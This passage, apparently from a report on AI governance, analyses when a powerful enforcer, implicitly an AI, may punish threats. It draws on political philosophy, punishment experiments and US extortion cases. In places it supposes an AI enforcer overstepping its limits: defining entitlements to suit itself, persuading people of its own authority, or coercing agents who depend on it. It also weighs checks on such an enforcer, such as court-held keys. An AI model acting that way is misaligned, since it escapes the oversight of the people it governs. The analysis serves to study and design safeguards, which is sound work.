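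A does the same to B. It was always up to A to leave B's 40 units alone, and now B must give up 10 units to make sure A does. White can also explain why a bystander who warns B about A does nothing wrong. The bystander gives B the same unpleasant information, but isn't refusing to control its own behaviour.

Blackmail involves a different responsibility. Telling Gold's spouse would cause a lot of pain, so even if Red is free to tell, Red should first consider whether the reasons for telling are good enough. By demanding money, Red lets the decision depend on whether Gold pays, which has nothing to do with those reasons. White thinks it would be much less objectionable for Red to say "tell your spouse, or I will". If the spouse ought to know, Gold's refusal to confess is a relevant reason for Red to tell them.

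This also explains what is wrong with the lawful threats that resemble blackmail. Whether to publish a drawing that many people find deeply offensive should depend on what the drawing is worth and how much it hurts them, not on whether their governments have signed a deal. Similarly, Alice should decide how to treat her animals based on how it affects them.

What the enforcer demands from A matters as much as what it threatens. If it says "withdraw your demand, or I will fine you", this is like asking Gold to confess, because A's refusal is relevant to whether A should pay a fine. White compares such cases to a basketball coach who makes players run laps if they are late for practice. But if the enforcer says "give me your research, or I will fine you", that is like Red asking for money. The threat would be wrong even if A fully deserved the fine.

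White's account doesn't show that the enforcer may fine anyone, since the coach's threat is innocent only if she has the right to order laps. It also leaves unclear, in some cases, which reasons are relevant. White accepts that a prosecutor may offer a defendant a deal by threatening further charges that the evidence supports. He cites an American case in which the prosecutor offered a man five years in prison for pleading guilty to forgery, and threatened to also charge him as a habitual criminal, which carried a life sentence, if he refused. The Supreme Court allowed it. But whether a man spends his life in prison shouldn't obviously depend on whether he saves the state a trial, and White's explanation of blackmail makes the deal look worse than he suggests. An enforcer that offered A a fine of 10 units for confessing at once and 30 otherwise would raise the same doubt.

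### Using A to influence other agents

Even if A has no right to extort, it can object to the reason for its fine. When A refuses to be deterred, the enforcer's best reason to keep fining it is the effect on other agents. The enforcer seems to be hurting A to warn them.

Kant wrote that we should never treat a person merely as a means, even when we punish him. Bronsther (2018), in *Two Theories of Deterrent Punishment*, calls the difficulty this raises for deterrent punishment the "Means Problem". He assumes that punishment is worth its expense only if it deters crime, but he also holds that we must not sacrifice people to reduce dangers they aren't responsible for. Finkelstein has a similar worry. She grants that shooting fleeing suspects might persuade later suspects to stop, but thinks that anyone who shoots a suspect needs a reason that applies to that suspect in particular.

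Quinn agrees that it would be wrong to punish an aggressor solely to deter others. His argument doesn't rely on deterring others, because the threat that justifies A's fine was made to A, to protect people from A. If the fine also discourages others, that is a welcome side effect. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, thinks Quinn concedes too much. He argues that the right of self-protection on which Quinn relies also allows people to punish an aggressor as a means of deterring others.

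Bronsther instead argues that A shares responsibility for the wider danger. The law against car theft protects us mostly because other people choose to obey it, not because the police guard our cars. Each person who is unwilling to obey makes everyone a little less secure, as each factory adds a little to the smog. Bronsther thinks the state may use such a person to deter others because this repairs the damage that person did. An offender who is still committed to crime is also part of the present danger, and the state can then appeal to collective self-defence as well.

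This reply works best when A's behaviour affects others. If A gets away with extortion and this encourages another agent to make a demand, A is partly responsible for that agent's target losing an average of 16 units. A isn't responsible for demands the other agent would have made anyway. Cogley quotes the philosopher Deirdre Golash, who argues that if Charles Manson's cellmate threatens your life, you may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate, however bad Manson is. An enforcer would be using A in the same way if it raised A's fine because an unconnected agent had become more aggressive.

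The philosopher David Boonin presses the objection further. If protecting innocent people justifies punishing offenders, it might also justify punishing their children, since that could protect even more people. He imagines a state that would save five other innocent people for each child it harmed. Cogley replies that his principle allows harm to be shifted only onto the person whose wrongdoing made it inevitable, so it can't justify harming a child to save five strangers. The principle would also forbid an enforcer from deleting copies of A that had nothing to do with the demand, even if A cared more about its copies than its money.

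### Who decides what belongs to B?

The test depends on who is entitled to what, and an enforcer strong enough to uphold entitlements may also be strong enough to define them. If "entitled" just means "allowed by the enforcer's rules", the enforcer will always pass. It could declare that no agent is entitled to criticise it, then fine A for criticising it. A could likewise declare that anyone within range of its device owes it 10 units.

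The obvious reply is that the test is about moral entitlements, which don't depend on anyone's rules. A would wrong B by destroying B's goods even if the enforcer had never existed. Quinn's argument strengthens this reply because it bases the right to punish on rights of self-protection that B already has. If the enforcer only acts on B's behalf, it can't do more to A than B could rightly have done. B has no right to silence A's criticism, so the enforcer can't get that right from B.

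Mendlow, writing about why the state may not punish people for their thoughts, argues that the state may punish a type of wrong only if it would also have the authority to stop it by direct force. This gives another limit on the enforcer, one it can't avoid just by changing a definition. The enforcer may disable a device that A is about to use against B, so this limit doesn't rule out a fine for using it. If A has the kind of mind that has rights, the enforcer may not remove the idea of extortion from A's mind, so it may not fine A for having the idea.

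These replies work when the moral facts are clear, as they are if A simply wants B's units. Suppose instead that B got the 10 units by mining under land that A claims to own. If A is right, it is only asking for its property back. It still may not threaten to destroy 40 of B's units, but it has a much better case than an ordinary extorter. Now suppose A is right, demands the 10 units and threatens only to take them back. If the enforcer fines A 30 units for that, it makes A worse off than A was entitled to be, in order to protect B's hold on something B doesn't own.

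A and B may both be sincere and still be unable to settle by moral argument where the boundary runs. Such disputes would be common in a world with new kinds of property, such as asteroids or copies of AI systems. Kant thought that property claims are only provisional without a public authority, because each side can only follow its own judgement. That gives A and B a reason to want a judge, but it doesn't make the strongest party the right judge. Rosebury describes the old idea that offenders forfeit their right against punishment, which would directly explain why A loses its claim to the 30 units. But forfeiture depends on conditions including a fair trial and a legitimate authority to punish, so whether A is still entitled to its units depends partly on who takes them and how.

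## Checking who may punish and by what procedure

Suppose the enforcer and a local gang each have a rule that anyone who threatens B must lose 30 units. The enforcer wants to keep the peace, while the gang wants A out of its territory. If A threatens B, either the enforcer or the gang could destroy 30 of A's units. A's conduct would be the same in both cases, so if only the enforcer may punish A, the reason must be who the enforcer is or how it reaches its decisions.

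### Kelsen's answer and Augustine's pirate

In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, considered whether the law contradicts itself by forbidding people to use force and then using force on those who disobey. He thought the contradiction was only apparent, because the law never forbids all force. It authorises certain people to use force in certain circumstances, and it treats their use of force as a sanction and the same act by anyone else as a wrong. For example, a man who locks his neighbour in a cellar commits kidnapping, but a jailer may lock up the same neighbour on a judge's order.

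By this standard, the enforcer can fine A without breaking its own ban, as long as its rules authorise the fine. If the rules allow it to destroy 30 units and it destroys 40, it wrongs A by destroying the extra 10.

Kelsen didn't think the authorised party had to be a central body. Raponi, in *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?*, explains that Kelsen counted wars and reprisals between states as the sanctions of international law. So a legal order could also authorise B to fine A. Political realists, who think states follow international law only when it suits them, reply that states also punish breaches only when it suits them, so B might not fine a useful ally, for example.

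A gang can authorise itself, which is a problem for Kelsen's answer. In *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine tells of a pirate captured by Alexander the Great. Alexander asked him why he infested the sea. The pirate answered that he did with one small ship what Alexander did with a great fleet, yet people called him a robber and Alexander an emperor. Augustine concluded that kingdoms without justice are only large gangs, because a gang also has a leader, members who have agreed to its rules, and a convention for dividing the loot.

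Kelsen knew the passage and didn't want to answer it by appealing to justice, because he was trying to describe law without judging it. On his account, each legal rule gets its authority from a higher one, up to the constitution. People who treat the constitution as binding presuppose what he called a *basic norm*, that one ought to follow the constitution. They have grounds to presuppose this only if the legal system based on it is by and large effective. A gang in a modern city doesn't have a legal order because the state's rules are more effective there. But a gang that controlled a territory for long enough would have one. Kelsen's example was the pirate states of the North African coast, which raided Mediterranean shipping for some three centuries. As Adams notes, it didn't matter to Kelsen whether a system got its control from enforcement or from obedience, so a ruler with a personality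 cult would qualify too.

For Kelsen, the ban legally binds even C, an agent that never accepted the enforcer, once the enforcer's system is effective overall. An enforcer stronger than everyone else could easily arrange that. But C can admit all this and still deny that the enforcer is justified in fining C. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Obligation* (1991) similarly argues that issuing a legal rule doesn't by itself justify using force to make people follow it. A designer can therefore use Kelsen's theory to make the ban consistent, but not to give C a justification for the fine that C has to accept.

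### Nozick's dominant protector

Nozick tried to supply such a reason in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines people without a government who hire firms to protect them, and one firm comes to dominate its area. A few people, whom he calls independents, don't join and insist on punishing wrongdoers themselves.

An independent might punish the wrong person or punish too harshly. Nozick argues that people may defend themselves against unreliable or unfair methods of judging them, and that the dominant firm may do this for its clients by forbidding independents to use such methods against them. In principle anyone may forbid the same thing, but only the dominant firm is strong enough to make everybody comply. It therefore ends up with a near-monopoly on punishment without claiming any right that an ordinary person lacks.

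But the firm has to compensate the independents for what they have lost. Nozick compares them to an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. He might never have had an accident, and the prohibition is for other people's safety, so those people should make up for the disadvantages he suffers. The cheapest way for the firm to compensate the independents is usually to protect them against its own clients, and it may charge them only what protecting themselves would have cost.

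Suppose C guards its property with a machine like the one Quinn imagined, which destroys 30 units belonging to anyone who extorts from C. The machine deters every extorter, but it also mistakes one harmless message in five for extortion. On Nozick's argument, the enforcer may forbid C to use the machine against members. If a member then extorts from C, and C loses an average of 16 units as B did, the ban has left C worse off than it was with the machine. The enforcer would owe C about 16 units for each such demand it failed to stop, less whatever C saved by switching the machine off. This seems a good rule for any enforcer that restricts people's own defenses, because it makes the enforcer pay for its failures.

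The argument doesn't support an enforcer with authority over everyone. Nozick's dominant firm can't intervene when one independent punishes another, so if neither C nor D has joined, the enforcer can't forbid C to punish D. It also can't forbid C's machine if the machine is as reliable and fair as the enforcer's own methods. But Nozick lets the firm judge for itself which methods are good enough, and expects it to publish a list of those it approves. A very capable AI might sincerely conclude that nobody else's methods are good enough.

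Some agents may also be impossible to compensate. Rothbard objected that no amount of protection could make up for what a convinced anarchist loses when a state appears. A government that values its sovereignty could similarly object that no amount of protection makes up for what it loses to the enforcer.

### Huemer's denial of special rights

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks that even a state that compensates people has no special right to coerce them. *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) opens with a man who captures vandals in his neighbourhood at gunpoint and locks them in his basement. He then asks his neighbours to pay for this service and threatens to lock up anyone who refuses. Most people would call this kidnapping and extortion, but governments also imprison offenders and threaten to imprison people who refuse to pay taxes.

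Huemer rejects the usual explanations of why governments are different, including consent, democratic votes and good consequences. He argues, for instance, that people don't consent to a government just by continuing to live where it would rule them anyway. This objection is even stronger against a worldwide enforcer, since C couldn't escape it by emigrating.

He accepts that some coercion is justified. If a lifeboat is sinking and the other passengers won't bail, one passenger may force them to at gunpoint. But that passenger may not then use the gun to make them pray or hand over their money. The emergency justifies only the force needed to deal with it, and any other passenger would be equally justified in using that force.

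In the example, then, the enforcer may disable A's device because anyone may. It may fine A only if B, or a stranger helping B, could rightly fine A. It may not fine C for failing to register or tax C to recover the 2 units it spent protecting B.

Huemer's view also removes the self-contradiction, because the enforcer no longer needs an exemption. The ban would allow every agent to threaten force to defend people's rights, but for no other purpose. The drawback is that the enforcer would lose its monopoly. C could also fine A, and could fine the enforcer if it extorted someone. Nozick would worry about the mistakes these private enforcers would make, while Huemer thinks competing security firms would have good reasons to settle their disputes peacefully. Neither was writing about firms that might own weapons so powerful that a single mistake could kill everyone.

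### Predictable force and the printed price list

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky's April 2026 defence of law, is more about what it is like to live under force than about who has a right to use it. It begins with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky once took this to mean that government is simply violence. He now thinks it matters a great deal that people can learn the rules and avoid being shot by paying their taxes.

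Yudkowsky describes lawful force as predictable, avoidable and limited to a few licensed sources, which for an American are a country, a state, a county and a city. He says that ordinary people use the word "violence" mainly for force that doesn't meet these conditions, which is why a call for a new law frightens them less than a call for street attacks.

A protection racket might charge every shop 10 units a month, hand out a printed price list, keep other gangs out of the district and never break the windows of a shop that paid. Shopkeepers could then predict its force, avoid it and name its only source. The racket would fail only the requirement that force be "licensed", which Augustine's pirate could have met by printing his own licence.

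Yudkowsky accepts that predictable force can be unjust, citing tenants who pay huge rents because the law forbids new housing. Predictability is still worth having, because B can plan for a certain loss of 10 units more easily than for an occasional loss of 40. To tell the racket from the enforcer, we also have to ask what people must do to avoid the force. Shopkeepers have to hand over their own money, whereas A only has to stop taking what belongs to B.

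One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but denied that states are the ones who provide it. The reader's example was the English Civil War. On this account, Parliament's force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was keeping to norms that the king was breaking, not because it was already part of the state. States can also be capricious, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge. If that is right, an official enforcer that picks its targets as it likes could fail Yudkowsky's test while a careful unofficial one passed.

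### What people think law is

Perhaps the enforcer gets its authority from what its subjects believe about it. Legal philosophers often claim to know what ordinary people believe about law, but they rarely ask them. *Law, Coercion and Folk Intuitions* (Miotto, Almeida and Struchiner, 2023) reports five studies that did, with 1,140 participants recruited online. The participants read about an imaginary society and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that it had a legal system.

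The first study asked participants whether Raz's society of angels, which has no penalties and nobody to enforce the rules, has a legal system. The average rating was 4.44, slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4. About 35% disagreed that it has one, and only 6% strongly agreed.

People rated human societies less generously. In the second study, Miotto and colleagues described eight versions of a country, varying whether it had penalties, enforcers and general compliance. Penalties mattered most, although the researchers had expected them to matter least. Penalties accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for enforcers and 3% for compliance.

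The later studies examined why people judged angels and humans differently. The table gives the average rating for the main societies without working enforcement.

| Society | What it lacks | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Morally perfect angels (first study) | Penalties and enforcers | 4.44 |
| Evil demons, described briefly | Penalties and enforcers | 4.12 |
| Evil demons, described in detail | Penalties and enforcers | 4.67 |
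| Peace-loving hippies | Penalties and enforcers | 4.06 |
| A country after a terrorist attack | Working police and army | 4.74 |

The demon case shows that the angels' good character wasn't the main explanation. Miotto and colleagues think that people expect law to be coercive where they believe it couldn't work otherwise. They also found that people insisted on penalties more when asked a general question than when judging a particular society. They conclude from the last two rows that people can accept that humans could have law without coercion if the story is detailed enough.

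The evidence for that conclusion is rather weak. The attack disables the police and the army, but the story doesn't say that the country's laws no longer prescribe penalties, and penalties were what mattered most in the second study. The story about the hippies does remove penalties, and its rating was not significantly above the midpoint. The samples weren't representative either. The average participant was under 27, and the first study excluded more than half of its 202 recruits because of an attention check that the researchers later judged hard to follow.

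The demons are the most instructive case for an enforcer. In the detailed version, their rules assign duties to torture babies and puppies. People still tended to agree that the demons had a legal system, though they presumably didn't think the demons had any right to run it. So even if everyone called the threat ban "law", that wouldn't show that the enforcer was entitled to uphold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* explains that philosophers use such intuitions to study our shared concept of law, or law's contingent or necessary features, which is different from finding out who may punish.

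### Whether people obey a punisher they chose

Other experiments have measured behaviour instead of asking for opinions. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011), 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 cooperatives played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping the money and sharing what the others put in.

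In some groups, one person acted as a monitor with the power to punish. The researchers chose some monitors at random and let the farmers elect others. The farmers responded more to elected monitors. *Monopolizing Punishment* (Fischer, 2016) reports that the two kinds of monitor punished in similar ways, which suggests that the difference was not simply due to elected monitors punishing more. A companion article on 1,541 farmers, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012), combines the game with data on real behaviour and also finds that the effect of a central punisher depends on how it came to power.

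In *Building the Leviathan* (2016), Gross, Méder and colleagues let players give one another their power to punish. Groups in which everyone punished separately failed to stop free riders. Groups that could transfer the power kept cooperating, because cooperative players who didn't want to punish gave their power to players who did.

But choosing the punisher doesn't always help. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted players into cooperative and uncooperative groups. The uncooperative groups contributed a lot when the experimenters imposed rules with high penalties, but failed to cooperate when they could vote on how to develop the rules. An enforcer dealing with many agents like A might therefore do better to impose the ban than to let them write it.

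These experiments are relevant to how well an enforcer would work. An enforcer that can issue only 25 fines can deter 100 agents like A, but not 200. If 200 are tempted and half of them hold back because they think the enforcer was fairly chosen, its fines are enough to deter the rest. So a reputation for legitimacy could help the enforcer as much as doubling the number of fines it can issue.

Actual authority is harder to establish, because people can be wrong about who has a right to rule them, as many believers in the divine right of kings were. Huemer argues that we should expect such mistakes. He cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people gave what they thought were dangerous electric shocks because a scientist told them to, and suggests that people would believe in political authority even if none existed. A persuasive AI could make the problem worse by producing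 the belief that it then cites as the basis for its authority.

The players elected the monitors, which counts for more than a good reputation. The vote is some evidence of consent, at least from those who voted for the winner. It doesn't show consent from players who voted for somebody else, and certainly not from C, who wasn't in the game.

### Procedures that a racket couldn't accept

An enforcer that can't get everyone's consent can still decide cases fairly. Raponi thinks international law needs impartial bodies to interpret and apply its rules more than it needs stronger sanctions, because someone has to establish what the rules require before anyone can properly enforce them. She lists four conditions that international law already places on countermeasures such as trade embargoes and frozen assets. A state that uses them must be seeking redress for a wrong, must give notice of what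 it will do and why, must keep its response proportionate, and must respect human rights. The fine in the example may not meet the first condition, because it gives B nothing.

The easiest thing to ask of the enforcer is to publish its rules, but this only helps if its subjects can understand them. An AI could publish ten million rules overnight, which would help a small country no more than keeping them secret.

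Notice is more demanding, because the enforcer has to tell a particular agent what it is about to do. Yudkowsky blames two wars partly on failures of notice. On one historical view, Hitler took the polite language of British diplomats to mean that Britain wouldn't fight for Poland, and Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake about Kuwait. But if the enforcer gives A an hour's warning before disabling the device, A can use it in that hour. It would make more sense to disable the device at once and explain afterwards, but give notice before any fine, because a fine can wait.

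Impartial judgement matters most when real threats are rare. If an enforcer reads 1,000 conditional announcements, of which 10 are threats, and recognises all 10 but mistakes 2% of the harmless ones for threats, it will fine about 30 agents, 20 of them innocent, and wrongly destroy 600 units. If a second judge must agree before any fine, and has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, the expected number of innocent agents fined falls to 0.4. A second copy of the same AI would probably misread the same messages.

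A judge also shouldn't gain from the verdict. *Punishment*, a review of research on why people and other animals punish, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from each punishment. Political interests can also undermine enforcement. The UN Security Council can authorise force against states that break international law, but each of its five permanent members can veto this, and vetoes have often left the Council unable to act. If an AI enforcer's founders had such a veto, its ban on threats would in practice apply to everyone except them.

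An appeal is useful only if the court can still undo the penalty. The enforcer in the example destroys the units it takes, so A could win its appeal and get nothing back. The enforcer would have to freeze the 30 units until the appeal ended. That delays the penalty, but A can't spend the units in the meantime.

A protection racket could copy many of these procedures. It already has published prices, it could send reminders before breaking windows, and its boss could hear complaints from shopkeepers who had paid twice. But it couldn't let an independent judge decide whether the shopkeepers owed it anything, because an honest judge would rule that they didn't, and that would end the racket. The enforcer should therefore accept a court that can rule on whether the enforcer had any right to act, as well as whether it followed its own rules. For example, if A claims that the 10 units were its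 own property, the court must be able to decide that A is right.

The court's rulings must also bind the enforcer. Under Kelsen's distinction, a fine that the rules don't authorise is the kind of force the enforcer forbids, so imposing one would make the enforcer contradict itself. Parliament could make war on Charles I when he broke the rules, but nobody could do that to an enforcer stronger than everyone else. Raponi cites the philosopher John Rawls, who agreed with Kant that a world government would become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn apart by civil wars. An irresistible enforcer would not face civil wars, so the remaining danger is despotism.

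Its designers might avoid this by building it so that it can't impose a fine unless a separate court supplies a cryptographic key. If the court refused, the fine would be blocked whether or not the enforcer respected the ruling. But A would pay the court up to 30 units to withhold the key, and a corrupt court could ask for 29.

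## Spotting sanctions that have become extortion

A court that charged A 29 units to withhold its key would obviously be committing extortion. Officials can also commit extortion while acting within their powers. For example, a fire inspector may close a restaurant that has blocked its fire exit. If he offers to ignore the violation in return for free dinners, that is extortion even though the restaurant broke the rule and he has the right to close it, because he is using that right to get meals he isn't owed.

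American courts have decided many cases like this, because officials often control something people need and can ask for almost anything in return. Under the *unconstitutional conditions doctrine*, a government may not withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. According to Levine, Nash and Schapiro's *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure*, judges consider how strong the interests are on each side, whether the condition is relevant to the benefit, and whether it is proportionate to the government's goal. Scholars disagree about whether the case law is coherent enough to call a doctrine, but the cases are still useful to anyone designing an enforcer.

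### A permit in exchange for something else

Coy Koontz owned 14.9 acres near Orlando and in 1994 wanted to build on 3.7 of them. Most of the land was officially wetland, so he needed permits from the local water district. He offered to give up any right to develop the other 11 acres. The district wanted more, and told him to either shrink his project to one acre or pay for improvements to land it owned several miles away, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Mgmt. Dist.* (2013). Koontz refused, the district denied the permits, and he sued.

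Two earlier cases had set the test. A government may ask a landowner for something in return for a permit only if the demand addresses a problem the building would cause (a *nexus*) and is roughly in proportion to that problem (*rough proportionality*). If a new shop will flood the road, the town can ask for a drain, but not for a swimming pool or a drain big enough for the whole county.

The district argued that the test didn't apply because it had refused the permits instead of granting them with conditions, and because it had asked for money instead of land. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, the second by five votes to four. Accepting the first would have let any official escape the test by saying "no, unless you pay" instead of "yes, if you pay". The Court held that an extortionate demand wrongs the owner even if he refuses it and keeps all his property, because it burdens his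 right to be compensated for what the government takes. It left the Florida courts to decide what he was owed, and they let an award of $376,000 stand.

The justices were deciding which test to use, so they didn't rule on whether the demand was excessive. A Florida trial judge had found that the demand failed on both nexus and proportionality. In *The Factual Reality of Koontz v. St. Johns*, Hageman (2015) agrees with the judge, pointing out that the district's scientist saw no fish or animals on her visit, yet concluded that the project would harm fish and wildlife. But a survey mentioned in the judgment found raccoons, rabbits, birds and a turtle, so the facts were a little less one-sided than that. Cost estimates for the off-site work also ranged from $10,000 to $150,000, which makes proportionality hard to judge.

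Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, agreed that a refusal can be as bad as a conditional approval. But she thought the district had only made suggestions, since it had also invited Koontz to propose alternatives. If courts treat every suggestion as a demand, she warned, sensible officials will stop talking to developers. Like a developer, A would often benefit from being able to ask what would satisfy the enforcer, so a rule that made the enforcer afraid to answer would hurt A.

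Suppose A needs the enforcer's permission to keep its device, which it also uses to clear rocks. The enforcer may ask A to fit a lock that stops the device from working on B's goods, but not to help pay for the enforcer's new data centre. A can object to that second condition even if the enforcer can refuse permission altogether, because an enforcer that can sell permission has a reason to refuse it for devices it knows are harmless.

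### Taking away what the target depends on

Elhauge used the Medicaid case to illustrate contrived threats, but the judges in the case reasoned differently. The Affordable Care Act asked states to extend Medicaid from certain groups of poor people to nearly everyone under 65 with an income below 133% of the poverty line. The federal government would pay the whole cost of the expansion at first and at least 90% later, but states that refused risked losing their existing Medicaid money.

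In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress may put conditions on how states spend a grant, because this ensures that the money is used as Congress intends. Threatening to end a separate, large grant instead pressures states to accept a new policy. Roberts then asked whether the states had a real choice. He compared the threat to end Medicaid funding with an earlier law that withheld 5% of a state's highway money if it let people under 21 buy alcohol. That would have cost South Dakota less than half of one percent of its budget, and the Court had called it mild encouragement. Roberts called the threatened loss of Medicaid funding "a gun to the head" (in the text reprinted by Teaching American History), as it would cost a typical state over 10% of its budget.

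The Court let the expansion go ahead but barred the government from taking existing funding from states that declined it. Only two other justices joined this part of Roberts's opinion, though four dissenters also thought the threat coercive and would have struck down the whole expansion. None of the justices said how large a share of a state's budget a threat must put at risk before it becomes coercive.

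The size of the threatened loss isn't a good test by itself. A policeman who asks for £5 to tear up a ticket is extorting money, even though the driver can easily say no. A court that threatens murderers with life in prison gives them very little choice and does nothing wrong. But size matters when the target has come to depend on whoever makes the threat. Roberts noted that states had spent decades building their own laws and agencies around Medicaid.

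Agents would come to depend on an enforcer in a similar way, so an enforcer with a monopoly on protection can extort them just by threatening to stop helping them. Suppose the enforcer has made C give up the machine that protected it, and now prevents attacks that would lose C 100 units a year. It then says it will withdraw this protection unless C opens its research to inspection, a demand that has nothing to do with threats. Because C can't go back to protecting itself, the right comparison is with the protection it has now. Withdrawing that protection would therefore be a sanction, even if the enforcer says it isn't one because it would take nothing that C owns.

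### Pressure that the target never sees

The officials in Florida and in Congress made their demands directly to the people they wanted something from, but in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the demand allegedly went to somebody else. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that supervises banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American lobby for gun owners, offered its members insurance through companies she regulated. One of its policies broke state law, because it covered deliberate crimes and the NRA was promoting it without a licence.

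The NRA claimed that Vullo went much further than enforcing that law. As the ABA Journal describes the allegations, she met privately with the insurance market Lloyd's of London and raised several technical infractions unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's then told its underwriters to end their contracts with the NRA.

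The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's case to continue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", a line quoted in FIRE's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Judges had to ask whether a reasonable person could see Vullo's words and actions, taken together, as a threat of official action meant to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. Her power over Lloyd's, her choice of words and Lloyd's reaction were all relevant.

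The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains that the justices had to assume the allegations in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* were true because a lower court had dismissed the case before trial. Vullo's lawyer denied the allegations. A federal appeals court dismissed the case again in 2025, so the NRA never had to prove them.

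Vullo could lawfully criticise the NRA, prosecute Lloyd's for its infractions, or decide that they were too trivial to pursue. But she couldn't lawfully offer, as she allegedly did, to ignore the infractions in exchange for help against a group she disliked. An enforcer would do the same thing if it offered to overlook late paperwork from C's bank in exchange for the bank closing C's account. The bank might welcome the offer, and C, who would have reason to complain, wouldn't know about it.

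Vullo allegedly used existing laws, but officials can also threaten to make new ones. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, studies how governments get internet companies to change their behaviour by hinting at regulation they may never introduce. At a 2017 hearing on disinformation, for example, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the companies to do something about the misuse of their platforms, "or we will". If the companies comply, there is no new law to debate in parliament or challenge in court.

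These threats are hard to recognise from their wording. In the 1970s, the chairman of the agency that licenses American broadcasters urged them to keep early-evening television suitable for children. He later testified that he had only been sharing some thoughts, but the broadcasters had quickly done what he wanted. Álvarez Ugarte therefore defines a regulatory threat as nearly any sign from an official with regulatory power that they want someone to act differently. He means this as a description and doesn't think all such threats are bad. The definition wouldn't work for a ban on threats, because the enforcer couldn't tell anyone it wanted them to act differently without breaking the ban.

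The legal scholar Tim Wu argues that when an industry is changing quickly, a regulatory threat can be better than a rule written by people who don't yet understand the problem. There is also evidence that threats work, from fields as different as oil prices and chemicals in Swedish textiles. Álvarez Ugarte mainly worries that officials can use threats in private to get what the law wouldn't let them require. He looked at 92 events from 2021 that a judge had described in a lawsuit over the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies. Of these, 51 were emails, 14 meetings and two phone calls, so about 73% took place out of public view.

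That figure probably isn't typical, because the lawsuit was about private pressure and its lawyers went looking for private messages. The Supreme Court also found the evidence in the case inadequate, and critics said the judge had misdescribed some of the messages. But the figure still shows how little an outsider would have seen. Álvarez Ugarte proposes requiring officials to record such conversations and disclose the records regularly. This would be much easier for an AI enforcer than for a government, since it could save every message it sent.

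An enforcer that could add to its own list of prohibitions would constantly be making regulatory threats, whether it meant to or not. If it told A that it found A's research troubling, A would wonder whether it was about to prohibit research. A could safely ignore the remark if the enforcer had no power to change the list.

### Fines as a source of income

A government that makes money from fines may not need to make special demands. The US Department of Justice's 2015 *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* found that officials in Ferguson, a small city in Missouri, planned increases in revenue from fines and pressed the police to deliver them. In the 2010 financial year, the city collected $1.38 million in court fines and fees, about 12% of its general revenue of $11.07 million. For 2015 it budgeted for $3.09 million out of $13.26 million, or about 23%. In 2010 the finance director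 warned the police chief that collections would be hard to raise unless officers wrote a lot more tickets.

Small fines could grow large. One woman received two tickets and a $151 fine, plus fees, for parking illegally once in 2007. She struggled to pay, missed court dates and payments, and the court added new charges each time. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and still owed $541. Officials got rid of tickets for their friends and colleagues. The police chief supervised the court's staff, so complaining to the court offered little remedy.

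Many of the people who paid these fines had broken a rule, and a city has a right to fine people who park illegally, so calling every ticket extortion would be an exaggeration. The woman's case comes much closer, because most of what she paid or still owed depended far more on how hard it was for her to get out of the system than on how much harm a badly parked car does.

In *Profit-Seeking Punishment Corrupts Norm Obedience* (2013), the economist Erte Xiao studied another problem with letting punishers profit. In her laboratory experiment, some participants knew that the punisher could make money by punishing, while others knew that the punisher could not. When punishers could profit, people no longer took a punishment as a sign that someone had broken a social norm, and punishment did much less to change how people behaved. The results of the experiment in Liberia were consistent with this.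 Both experiments used simple games with small stakes, but it is plausible that profit makes punishment weaker evidence of wrongdoing, just as a red card would be weaker evidence of a bad tackle if the referee earned £100 for each one.

The enforcer in the example destroys the 30 units it takes from A. Xiao's result suggests one good reason to destroy them. The enforcer gains nothing from the fine, so other agents can be more confident that A really made a threat. Giving all 30 units to B would avoid the waste, but B would then profit by 20 whenever A extorted 10 from it, and might start to invent threats.

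### Selling A its fine back

These cases suggest five warning signs that an official is turning a lawful penalty into extortion. The official demands something unrelated to the offence, offers to waive the penalty in exchange for something, or gains from the punishment. The pressure may also be off the record, and the official may be free to choose whom to charge. The table, which treats the NRA's allegations as true, shows where each sign appears.

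| Sign | Koontz | Medicaid | Vullo | Ferguson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated demand | Work on land miles away | A new programme, in return for old money | Dropping the NRA as a client | Mostly absent |
| Penalty waived for a price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Waived for friends |
| Gain to the punisher | Better wetlands on its own land | A policy it wanted | Harm to a group she opposed | Up to 23% of revenue |
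| Off the record | No | No, it was in the law | Yes | Partly |
| Choice of whom to charge | Wide power to refuse permits | Left to one official | Yes | Yes |

None of these signs proves extortion. Courts have to collect fines, police have to choose which speeding drivers to stop, and a regulator may privately tell a company about a mistake before making it public. The strongest sign is an unrelated demand combined with an offer to waive the penalty, because it shows that the official cares more about getting something else than about the offence.

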